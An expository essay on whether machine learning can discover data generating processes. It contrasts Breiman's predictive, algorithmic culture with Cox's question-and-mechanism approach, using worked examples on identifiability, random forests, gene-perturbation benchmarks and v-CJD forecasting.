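# Discovering data generating processes with machine learning, and the risks of letting data choose the model

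## What a data generating process is, and what it means to discover one

A data generating process is whatever produced a set of data, including how people measured the variables and how cases entered the data set. For a hospital's records of blood pressure and heart failure, the process includes the patients' physiology, the accuracy of the pressure cuffs, the doctors' decisions about whom to test, and any rule clerks used to drop incomplete files. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long disagreed about how much of such a process an algorithm can recover from data without a theory to start from. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "discover" for quite different achievements.

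Measurement and selection belong in the definition because they can create patterns by themselves. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mechanic who records only cars that do not start. Among cars in general, a flat battery and a broken starter are presumably unrelated. Among the mechanic's cars they are related, since a car with a good battery that still won't start probably has a broken starter. This dependence comes entirely from the choice of cars.

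### Models, parameters and held-out data

A model is a mathematical stand-in for the process, or for some part of it. The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box: input variables x go in on one side and responses y come out on the other. A data model fills the box with an explicit probability model and assumes that this model generated the data. A common choice is linear regression,

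y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + noise,

where the noise stands for everything that moves y and that nobody measured. The numbers b₀, b₁ and so on are the model's parameters. The analyst fixes the form of the equation beforehand and estimates the parameters from the data, usually by picking the values that make the squared errors smallest. An algorithmic model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, is a function whose job is to predict y from x. Its user treats the process behind the data as unknown.

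A model nearly always fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. A curve with as many adjustable parameters as there are data points can pass through every point, noise included, and then miss the next one badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. To guard against it, they usually fit the model on one part of the data, the training data, and measure its errors on held-out data, which played no role in the fitting. In the 1970s Breiman worked on a project to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. The project used the first five years of readings for training and the last two for testing. The final predictor gave too many false alarms, and Breiman considered the project a failure.

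When data are too scarce to set a large part aside, researchers can use cross-validation instead. On several small data sets, Breiman left out a random tenth of the cases, fitted the model to the rest and computed the error on the omitted tenth. He did this 100 times and averaged the errors.

Both procedures test a model on new cases from the same source. The theory behind them assumes that old and new cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which Breiman calls the only assumption in the theory of algorithmic modelling. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, which occurs when conditions differ between fitting the model and using it.

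### Seeing a value and setting it

One way to cause such a shift is to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with umbrellas in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Mooij and colleagues use interventions to define cause. X causes Y if setting X to one value gives a different distribution of Y than setting X to another, with the rest of the system left alone.

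Observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value can have very different implications, even in a small system. In an example from *From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016), a common cause z varies around zero, x equals 5z, and y equals x + 5z. When x is observed to be 1, 5z must also be 1, so y is 2. Setting x to 1 doesn't change z, so 5z still averages zero and y averages 1.

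The mechanism is the part of the process that stays stable and determines what would happen under an intervention. Whether data can reveal it depends on identifiability. A feature of the process is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) applies this idea to one question at a time. A question about the mechanism has an identified answer when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the assumptions gives the same answer. If those mechanisms only narrow the answer to a range, it is partially identified. Processes that the available data cannot tell apart form an equivalence class.

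### Four meanings of discovery

European countries with more breeding storks tend to have more human births. An analyst could claim four kinds of discovery about this pattern, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest is predicting new cases from the same source. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that storks predict birth rates reasonably well, and an analyst can check this on countries left out when fitting the model, without knowing why the pattern exists.

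An analyst might also find a formula, such as a short equation that gives births as a function of storks. Symbolic regression searches for both the formula and its parameter values. People can read a formula, compare it with theory and work out its consequences far from the data, which they can seldom do with a neural network. But a formula is not causal just because it is short. Schölkopf and colleagues, who regard systems of differential equations as the gold standard for describing natural phenomena, warn that such equations can correctly describe how a system changes over time and still miss the mechanism, for example because an unobserved cause drives several of the variables.

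A third kind of discovery is finding which variables cause which. Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as a common cause of storks and births, since a large country has room for more of both. The resulting graph has an arrow from area to storks, another from area to births, and none between storks and births. From this graph alone, a government could tell that importing storks would not increase births, but not how strongly births respond to land area.

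In the most demanding sense, discovering a data generating process means finding the mechanism that still holds when conditions change. An analyst who knew this mechanism could forecast births after a war or a new child allowance, even if no country in the data had gone through either. The analyst cannot test such a forecast on countries held out from the old data.

Schölkopf and colleagues set out a similar ladder in a table of model types. Statistical models predict only under unchanged conditions. Causal graphs also predict under interventions. Structural causal models, which attach an equation to each variable, can also answer what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. Physical models do all of this and give insight into how the system works. The table marks whether each type can be learned from data with a "yes" for statistical models and a question mark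 for the other three, and most of the dispute between the positions is about whether those three can be.

### Two processes that no observation separates

A learner can succeed completely in the first sense and make no progress in the third. The following example shows why. Suppose X measures how much people exercise and Y measures their mood. Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

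In process A, exercise (X) affects mood (Y). X is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and then Y = 0.6X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and normal with mean 0 and variance 0.64. In process B, mood affects exercise. Y is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and then X = 0.6Y + noise, where the noise has the same distribution as in process A and is independent of Y.

Under A the variance of Y is 0.6² × 1 + 0.64 = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y, the average of their product when both means are 0, is 0.6. Under B the same sum gives X a variance of 1, and the covariance is again 0.6. Two variables that are jointly normal have no features beyond their means, variances and covariance. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of X and Y, is therefore the same for both processes. Its density is

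p(x, y) = (1 / 1.6π) · exp[ −(x² − 1.2xy + y²) / 1.28 ],

and swapping x and y leaves the formula as it was.

An analyst who sees a person with X = 2 should predict a mood of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, whether A or B generated the data. This rule's average squared error on held-out data will be 0.64 in both cases, and no predictor that uses only X can do better.

Suppose a health service now gets people to exercise at level 2. The intervention replaces whatever used to determine X and leaves the equation for Y in place. Under A that equation is Y = 0.6X + noise, so the mean of Y becomes 1.2. Under B, X does not affect Y, so the mean of Y stays at 0. The best possible predictor forecasts a mean of 1.2 in both cases, which is correct under A but overstates the programme's effect under B.

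The two processes can also tie when their slopes and noise variances differ. *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference* (Eslami, 2026) gives an example where Y = 0.8X + noise of variance 1, so Y has variance 1.64. The reverse process, in which Y generates X, produces the same joint distribution with a slope of 0.8/1.64, about 0.488, and noise of variance about 0.610. When an experimenter raises X, the mean of Y rises with slope 0.8 in the first model and stays at zero in the reverse model.

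### Sampling error and non-identifiability

More data would reduce the sampling error in the analyst's estimate of the slope, but would not show which of the two candidate answers to the health service's question is right. With 100 observations, the estimate will fall within about 0.16 of the true slope of 0.6 in 95% of samples. That margin shrinks to about 0.016 with 10,000 observations and about 0.0016 with a million. The two candidate answers remain 1.2 apart at each of these sample sizes.

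McCormick proves a general version of this. Each possible data set is as likely under process A as under process B, so any rule for turning data into an answer returns "1.2" equally often under both, and likewise "0". The probabilities of these two answers add up to at most one, so at least one of them is a half or less. Under the process for which that answer is correct, the rule fails at least half the time. This holds for any number of observations, so no rule does better than a coin toss in the worst case.

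An experiment on 25 people is enough to settle this question, which a million observational cases leave open. If a researcher sets X to 2 for all 25, their average mood will be near 1.2 under A and near 0 under B, with a standard error of at most 0.2.

Assumptions can also break the tie. According to *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012), older methods for linear causal models used only covariances and usually needed extra information, such as the order of the variables in time, to identify the full model. The paper shows that the full model is identifiable if the relations are linear, the noise is not normal and there are no unmeasured common causes. The example above is therefore a special case, and a real data set may well contain evidence of causal direction that would be absent if the noise were normal. The paper also states that observational data alone can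 never fully prove a causal model valid.

The condition about common causes matters a great deal. Let Z be general health, a standard normal variable that nobody measured. In process C, X = 0.9Z + noise of variance 0.19, and Y = −0.3X + Z + noise of variance 0.45. Healthy people exercise more and feel better, while exercise itself lowers mood slightly. X and Y again have means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, so process C belongs to the same equivalence class as A and B. But setting X to 2 now moves the mean of Y to −0.6. Other coefficients on Z can make the effect of X on Y any size, positive or negative, without changing the observations. Lopez-Paz extends the point to relations of any shape, stating that hidden common causes can reproduce any pattern of dependence if the functions that link them to their effects are rich enough.

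### The positions

Breiman wanted statisticians to rely less on assumed models and to judge any model by how accurately it predicts new cases. By discovery he meant predicting what the process will produce, but he added that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism.

The British statistician David Cox, who replied to him in the same journal, preferred to start from a question and some understanding of the underlying process, and advised against automatic model selection where it could be avoided. He cared about discovering the mechanism, and doubted that one type of study could often establish it.

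Researchers who recover equations from data claim to find formulas. Where a formula keeps working under new conditions, they claim the mechanism as well.

Causal discovery researchers claim they can find which variables cause which, often without an experiment, if certain assumptions about the process hold.

McCormick represents the view that, of all this, data alone can provide only predictions and formulas that fit. On this view, an analyst who claims a mechanism must rule out its rivals, either by stating assumptions that exclude them or by collecting data that discriminate between them. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the same argument about causal structure, because several structures remain compatible with what machine learning can infer from observation, however elaborate the method.

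## Breiman's case for algorithms over assumed models

Breiman formed his views outside the university. He gave up a career as an academic probabilist, worked as a freelance consultant for thirteen years, and joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. His clients paid for solutions, and he got used to judging a model by its accuracy on held-out data. When he returned to the statistical journals, he found that nearly every article began by assuming that a particular model had generated the data, then derived mathematical consequences from that model.

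Breiman's 2001 paper divides statisticians into two cultures by how they treat the unknown process that generates data. One culture uses data models and the other uses algorithmic models. He guessed that 98% of statisticians used data models. The algorithmic culture had developed since the mid-1980s, mostly among young computer scientists, physicists and engineers. They worked on problems such as speech and handwriting recognition, for which nobody could write down a credible data model.

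### Conclusions about the wrong mechanism

Breiman's central complaint was that statisticians fit a data model, drew conclusions from its parameters, and treated them as conclusions about nature's mechanism. Such conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and they apply to nature only if the model resembles it closely enough. One of his examples was a study of whether a university paid women less than men. It regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination.

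That coefficient estimates the pay gap between men and women with equal records only if salary is a weighted sum of those measures. Suppose instead that pay rises steeply with the first few publications and then levels off, and that men and women publish different amounts on average. A straight-line equation will then predict pay wrongly for both groups, and the error can distort the gender coefficient.

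Goodness-of-fit tests, the usual way data modellers check a model before drawing conclusions from it, can fail to reject a wrong model. Such a test is meant to reject a model when the data depart from it by more than chance would explain. Breiman tried standard tests on simulated data with seven input variables and a degree of nonlinearity that he controlled, and they did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He also cited theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, which found that such a test has little chance of rejecting a wrong model unless the analyst specifies in advance what kind of departure to look for. With seven variables, a linear model could already be missing any of 28 squares and pairwise products.

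Plots of the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values, have the same weakness. William Cleveland, a founder of residual analysis, admitted at a 1993 seminar that the method could not uncover lack of fit in more than four or five dimensions. Goodness-of-fit tests also no longer apply if the analyst has dropped or added variables after looking at the data.

### Many good models of the same data

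If the tests are weak, many models will pass them. Breiman used the name Rashomon effect for cases where many different models fit or predict about equally well, after a Japanese film in which four people report the same facts about a crime but give very different accounts of what happened. A more recent name is model multiplicity. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. An analyst who publishes just one of these equations gives readers a list of important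 variables that the other two contradict.

Held-out data do not remove the problem, since the competing models may have nearly equal errors on those data too. The problem also affects algorithmic models. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions, which had about equal error but gave different pictures of the data. Averaging over the competing models often makes predictions more accurate, but someone who wants to know which variables matter still has to choose among the models.

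Multiplicity is different from belonging to the same equivalence class. Models that predict about equally well on average usually disagree about particular cases, so a large enough sample can distinguish them. The two processes in the exercise-and-mood example imply identical observations, so no sample can distinguish them.

### Accuracy as the yardstick

Breiman proposed judging a model by giving it the same case x that went through nature's box, then comparing its output y′ with nature's output y. The closer y′ is to y on cases that weren't used to fit the model, the better the model imitates nature. Predictive error applies equally to regressions and neural networks, and it can rank candidate models, whereas a goodness-of-fit test only accepts or rejects each one.

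Breiman worked this way in the 1970s on two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One used large linear regressions to build the ozone predictor that failed. The variables were pruned, squares and products of the remaining ones were added, and the resulting set was pruned again. Breiman later regretted that he could not retry the problem with newer algorithms.

In the other project, the EPA wanted a quick way to tell whether a compound contained chlorine, because many toxic compounds contain chlorine or a related element. A mass spectrometer breaks up a compound's molecules and records how often fragments of each weight occur. Trained chemists could work out the structure from this record, called a spectrum, but the agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and could not pay for enough chemists. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure, and he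 chose 25,000 at random for training and kept the rest for testing. The standard statistical methods were hard to adapt because heavier molecules have longer spectra, so he used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. It correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

Researchers on the project first studied how chlorine shows up in a mass spectrum, then used this knowledge to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions for the algorithm to choose from. So one of the early successes behind Breiman's argument relied on a good deal of chemistry, although it used no probability model for the data. Its test was also easier than the ozone predictor's, because the held-out compounds were a random part of the same database, whereas the ozone predictor was tested on two later years.

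### Occam: accuracy against simplicity

A single decision tree is easy to read. Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that explained delays in the state's criminal courts. One split separated District N, where cases took longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that this confirmed an old suspicion. He graded trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction.

A random forest gives up the readability of a single decision tree for accuracy. To grow each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample by picking n cases at random, with replacement, from the n training cases. Some cases appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. The algorithm splits this sample in two with a question about one variable, such as whether a blood value exceeds 40. It considers only a few variables, picked at random for each split, and chooses the question that best separates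 the classes. Then it splits each part again, and so on. After the algorithm has grown perhaps 100 trees, each tree votes on a new case, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. When the response is a number, the forest averages the trees' predictions.

Averaging helps because the trees make partly different errors. If the prediction of each of B trees has variance σ², and any two trees have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average is

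ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

With ρ = 0.3 and 100 trees, this comes to about 0.31σ². Adding trees shrinks only the second term. Choosing variables at random makes the trees less alike, which lowers ρ and shrinks the first term.

Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forests had lower error on all ten. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% in classifying breast tumours, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set. On four data sets from an earlier comparison of 18 methods, the forest ranked first each time. But a neural network handcrafted for reading postal codes made errors on 5.1% of digits, compared with 6.2% for a standard forest.

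Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability because nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. He named the conflict between accuracy and simplicity after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the predictor works.

### Bellman: more variables as a help

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the difficulties of working with many variables. Statisticians had long responded by reducing the number of variables before fitting a model. Breiman pointed out that each discarded variable may carry a little information, and that some newer methods did better when the analyst added variables.

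His main example was the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Those nearest cases are the support vectors. If no flat boundary separates the classes, the analyst can add squares, products and higher powers of the original variables until one does. Thirty variables become about 40,000 when the analyst includes all products up to the fourth degree. One would expect severe overfitting. But a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik states that, when a separating boundary exists, the expected error on new cases is at most

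(expected number of support vectors) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of training cases. With 10,001 training cases and 300 support vectors on average, the bound is 3%, however many variables there are. The protection has a limit, because the number of support vectors itself tends to grow as the analyst adds variables.

### Getting information out of a forest

Breiman's biostatistician friends told him that doctors can interpret a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. He accepted that doctors could not interpret a forest and would prefer a model they could read. But he argued that the point of a model is to provide accurate information about how inputs and responses are related, and that a model too complicated to read can provide it.

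Breiman measures a variable's importance using the cases that each tree's bootstrap sample left out. The algorithm shuffles the variable's values among those cases, so that each patient gets another patient's blood pressure, for example, and runs the cases down the tree again. If the forest relies on the variable, the error rate goes up, and the percentage increase is the variable's importance.

Breiman tried this on records of 19 variables measured in 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. He estimated most of the error rates below by cross-validation.

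| Method | Variables used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3% |

In the full logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their standard deviations, but a regression on those two did worse than predicting survival for everyone. Variables 12 and 17 ranked highest in the forest. A model using either one alone was nearly as accurate as the full forest, and using both did not improve accuracy because they are highly correlated.

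This explained an earlier result from Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron, who had drawn 500 bootstrap samples from the same records and repeated the variable selection on each. None of the four variables in the original analysis was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take the original selection too seriously. Breiman saw that variables 12 and 17 had been replacing each other. One or the other appeared in seven of the ten selections that Diaconis and Efron listed.

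The example is persuasive about the danger of judging a variable's importance by its regression coefficient, but it is weaker evidence for forests. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients out of 155. Breiman also picked variables 12 and 17 using all the patients and then tested them on subsets of the same patients, so the 14.3% error rate is probably too low. And a logistic regression on variable 12 alone beat the one on all 19, so some of the forest's advantage came from relying on the right variable rather than from its flexibility.

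In records of 345 patients with liver complaints, the forest had an error rate of 28% and ranked three blood tests as most important. It also measures how similar two patients are. When Breiman used this measure to group the severe cases, they formed two clusters, one with high scores on those three tests and one with low scores. A logistic regression would not have shown him these clusters. In his genetic example, which had 81 tissue samples from three classes of lymphoma, the forest used all 4,682 measured genes without prior selection. Its error rate was low, and the importance it gave each gene agreed with other algorithmic methods.

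Breiman claimed to have learned from such results about the relation between inputs and outputs, but not to have recovered the biology of hepatitis or lymphoma. Shuffling a column of blood values shows how much the forest relies on that column, but not what would happen to a patient whose blood value a doctor changed. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes his rejoinder to Cox and other critics, in which he distinguished the cultures by whether the analyst is "modeling the inside of the box or not". He was also willing to use data models where they suited the problem.

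### Whether flexible learners predict better

Rudin, a computer scientist who works on interpretable models, uses the Rashomon effect to argue against the Occam dilemma. If very many models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple. When the set of models with close to the lowest error is large, it contains whole neighbourhoods of similar functions. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a large neighbourhood around a good complicated model is likely to include a simple model that is nearly as good.

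Rudin argues that noise enlarges the set of equally good models. Noisy outcomes make complicated models generalise worse, so analysts move towards simpler classes of function, in which a larger share of the models look equally good. Her argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simple class can approximate the complicated one. She accepts that very complex neural networks perform best when the input almost completely determines the answer, as in recognising whether a photograph shows a chair.

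Rudin also thinks that Breiman compared forests with poor examples of simple models. His tree-growing program picked one split at a time by a rule of thumb and never searched for the best tree as a whole. Modern computers can do that search in seconds or minutes, and the trees they find can be both small and accurate. She counts as simple any model that fits on a sheet of paper, including additive models, which have the form

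score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

with a separate curve for each variable. Such a model can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot do.

Breiman's own comparisons fit her distinction fairly well. The forest cut the error by almost three quarters for letters, which are usually easy to identify from the image, and hardly at all for diabetes. From 2007 onwards, Rudin tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from very noisy records, and similarly found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could understand the regression, so they could point out faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions.

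The Fragile Families Challenge tested the matter on a larger scale. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child, and contained almost 13,000 variables collected up to age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades, eviction and material hardship, and scored them on families whose outcomes they had kept back. The score was

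R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of predicting the training average),

so that a perfect model scores 1 and the average scores 0. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert in the field. The result doesn't show that flexible methods predict worse than simple ones. It shows that with these variables and this many families, there was little for their flexibility to pick up.

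### The dispute over predicting gene perturbations

Biologists can use CRISPR, a tool for altering genes and their activity, to turn a chosen gene up or down, and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in single cells. They cannot try every gene and every combination, so several groups have built deep neural networks to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. These networks are tested on interventions left out of their training data, which is a harder test than most of Breiman's.

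Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep models with deliberately crude rivals. Five of the seven were foundation models, which had already trained on large collections of cell data. In one test the models learned from 100 experiments on single genes and 62 on pairs of genes, and then had to predict another 62 pairs. The rival for a pair A and B was a sum,

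prediction = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y_A and y_B are the average gene activities after perturbing A or B alone, and y₀ is the activity in untreated cells. It used no data on pairs at all, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error. The sum cannot predict interactions, which are effects of a pair that differ from the sum of its parts. But the deep models were no better at finding these than a rival that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

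For single genes missing from the training data, none of the deep models consistently beat an even simpler baseline, which predicted the average of all the training experiments for every gene. Other teams got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found a simple baseline that outperformed the leading deep models. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2026), in *Systema*, found that averages performed comparably to three established methods on ten data sets.

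Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, blame the measures of error. They tested whether each of 13 measures could distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one on 14 data sets. Squared error and a common correlation measure often could not. On measures that passed this test, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear models, and in some cases the sum for pairs. The work comes from Shift Bioscience, which promotes such models for finding drug targets, but the objection has a sound mathematical basis.

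Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, derive it. Let m be the response that all perturbations share and s the part specific to one gene, so that the true response is m + s. Suppose a laboratory repeats the experiment and obtains m + s plus measurement noise of total variance V. Now take as the prediction m plus a fraction a of the difference between this repeat and m. Its expected squared error is

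(1 − a)²‖s‖² + a²V + constant,

where ‖s‖² is the squared size of the specific part and the constant comes from noise in the data used for scoring. The error is smallest at a = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + V). If ‖s‖² = 1 and V = 4, that is a = 0.2. Leaving out the constant, the shared response alone (a = 0) has an error of 1, while the complete repeat of the experiment (a = 1) has an error of 4. Squared error can therefore rank a prediction that ignores the gene above an actual repeat of the experiment. In real data from one cell line, Huang and colleagues also found the lowest error at a = 0.2.

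The same arithmetic affects training, because a network that learns by minimising squared error can drift towards the average. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues noticed that some networks gave nearly the same prediction for every perturbation. *Diversity by Design* (2025), an earlier paper from the Shift group, reports better models after giving more weight to the genes that carry the biological signal.

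Deep models do not clearly do better on a different measure, though. Huang and colleagues counted how often a prediction had the right direction for the 100 genes that responded most strongly. In one cell line, a flexible but fairly simple method called kernel ridge regression got about 2.3 more genes right than the average did. It showed no advantage in a second cell line, and the result on a third data set was too uncertain to call. With a tenth of the training experiments, the gain was practically zero. The only neural network they tested gained nothing on any of the three data sets, but they trained it in just one configuration.

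Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 measures. The results depended strongly on the measure and the size of the perturbation's effect, and no method generalized consistently to new cell types. Correlations between predicted and observed activity exceeded 0.95 on most data sets, but these are less impressive than they sound because most genes hardly respond to most perturbations.

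Some deep models have since beaten the strong rivals. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes one called TxPert, published in May 2026. It outperformed the sum on unseen pairs, and earlier baselines on unseen single genes and in other cell lines. TxPert draws on knowledge graphs, databases of known relations among genes. The most accurate model in the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues was linear and had learned about each perturbation from experiments in another cell line. In both cases the improvement came with relevant outside information, much as the chlorine tree depended on questions people had drawn from chemistry.

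The dispute also shows a limit of Breiman's criterion, predictive accuracy, which can rank models only after someone has decided which errors count. A biologist looking for the few genes that respond to a treatment has little use for a prediction of the average response, however small its squared error. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* regards the dispute as unsettled and advises researchers to choose the measure based on how they want to use the predictions.

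## Cox's case for starting from a question and a process

One of the default models Breiman complained about was David Cox's proportional hazards model for survival times, introduced in 1972. According to Breiman, by 2001 it had become the standard in medical journals, and nobody worried that other models might fit equally well and lead to different conclusions. In his comment on Breiman's paper, Cox pointed out that his 1972 article had itself compared several models, and that people often quoted it but probably rarely read it. He thought Breiman's account of mainstream statistics was a caricature, but had enough truth in it to be thought-provoking.

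### The question and the meaning of the data

Breiman's paper opens, "Statistics starts with data." Cox preferred to start with an issue, a question or a scientific hypothesis, which might change as the analysis went on. He didn't expect Breiman to disagree much. Richard Olshen, who wrote a book on decision trees with Breiman, wrote in *Remembering Leo Breiman* (2010) that he had preferred Cox's approach on this point for years.

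Many analyses start from a model rather than a question. Zhao (2021), in *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, describes a free statistics clinic at Cambridge where clients typically ask how to fit a certain model to their data. When he asks why they want that model, they often reply that a supervisor gave them the data and the model. Sometimes he learns enough about the problem to suggest a better model, but the client rarely wants it, usually because no ready-made software exists for it.

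Cox added that even an analyst who begins with data has to know what the recorded values mean, how cases entered the data set, how large the measurement errors are and why some values are missing. He found it hard to see how anyone could deal with at least some of these without a probability model.

Measurement error shows why. Take process A from the exercise-and-mood example, in which each unit of exercise X raises mood Y by 0.6. Suppose researchers don't observe X itself but a questionnaire score W = X + error, where the error is independent of everything else and has variance 0.5. The slope of mood on the questionnaire score is then

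0.6 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4.

An algorithm trained on W and Y will find 0.4, which is the right number for predicting mood from further questionnaires but understates the effect of a unit of actual exercise. Researchers can't estimate the variance of the error from W and Y alone. They could estimate it by giving some people the questionnaire twice, but they would need a probability model of the error to turn the two answers into a correction.

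*The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures* (2021) extends this criticism to data modellers, who can also take a data set as given and argue only about what to do with it.

### Predicting for conditions nobody has observed

Cox agreed that prediction matters and wrote that the best test of a theory is whether it predicts in new contexts. He objected that Breiman's tests used new cases from the same context. He named two questions for which no held-out data existed: how the British epidemic of v-CJD would develop, and how a 10% cut in medical X-rays would change the number of cancers in the United States.

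Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (v-CJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Britain had 28 deaths in 2000. A curve fitted to the yearly deaths could not show whether the epidemic was peaking or just beginning, because that depended on how long infected people take to fall ill. In *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection*, Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2002) estimated that infected cattle would cause between 50 and 50,000 future deaths.

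A year later, Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2003), in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, published a new forecast from a model of the process. Simplified, the model multiplies five quantities for each age group and year, and adds up the results over all possible dates of infection:

expected deaths = people × exposure to infected beef × susceptibility at that age × chance of that incubation period × chance of not dying of something else first.

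The model based exposure on estimates of how many infected cattle had been sent to slaughter, and it allowed for controls that kept the riskiest tissues out of food from mid-1989. The death counts contain no direct record of either. After fitting the model to the 121 deaths up to the end of 2002, the team expected 40 more, with a 95% prediction interval from 9 to 540. The forecast covered only the 40% of the population with the genetic type found in every patient tested by then. About 50 more deaths followed in that group, judging by the totals in Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*. Nobody in Britain is known to have died of the disease since 2016.

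This supports Cox only in part. Knowledge of the process did not make the early forecasts precise. Their upper limit fell from about 50,000 to 7,000 and then to 540 within two years, and Ghani and colleagues attribute the fall entirely to new data on cases. Process models can also be wrong because of their assumptions. A 2010 forecast gave a median of 390 further cases and a possible 3,000, because it assumed that many silent carriers would infect others. That second wave has not come. To test their own model, Roberts and colleagues fitted it to cases up to 2006. It predicted about 7 cases for the following years, but 18 occurred.

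The X-ray question is harder for a purely predictive method because it concerns an intervention. An algorithm trained on hospital records would associate scans with higher cancer rates, partly because doctors scan people they suspect of having cancer. In *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the cancers caused by CT scans, which use X-rays, from the doses patients receive. They started with the roughly 93 million scans performed in the United States in 2023 and simulated the dose to 18 organs using records of some 121,000 examinations. They then applied estimates of cancer risk per unit of dose, which come mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and projected about 103,000 future cancers. Since the projection is linear in dose, cutting every dose by 10% would prevent about 10,300 of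 them.

The 90% uncertainty limits were 96,400 and 109,500. But when the team changed the organ doses by 20% in either direction, the estimate moved to 79,900 or 126,600. Cox had warned that formal intervals describe uncertainty under idealised conditions and are often lower bounds on the real uncertainty. No study has measured these risks directly in adults who had CT scans, and measuring them over a lifetime would take decades.

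### What a statistical model should do

In his comment, Cox lists requirements from a 1996 book he wrote with Nanny Wermuth. Adequate fit is last on the list, and Cox wrote that fit is "not the primary basis for model choice". The v-CJD model of Ghani and colleagues illustrates each item.

| Requirement | How the v-CJD model meets it |
|---|---|
| Link with background knowledge | Related human diseases have long and very variable incubation periods, and the model allows for this. |
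| Connection with previous work | The team had used the same model before, so readers could compare the new upper limit of 540 with the earlier 7,000. |
| Some pointer towards a generating process | Infected cattle enter the food supply, people eat them, and some fall ill after a delay. |
| Main parameters that each have a clear meaning in the subject | The mean incubation period, estimated at 12.6 years, can stand beside the 10 to 13 years estimated for kuru, a related disease. |
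| Random variation described well enough to assess precision | Deaths follow a Poisson distribution, so if the model expects 20, the actual number will typically differ by four or five. |
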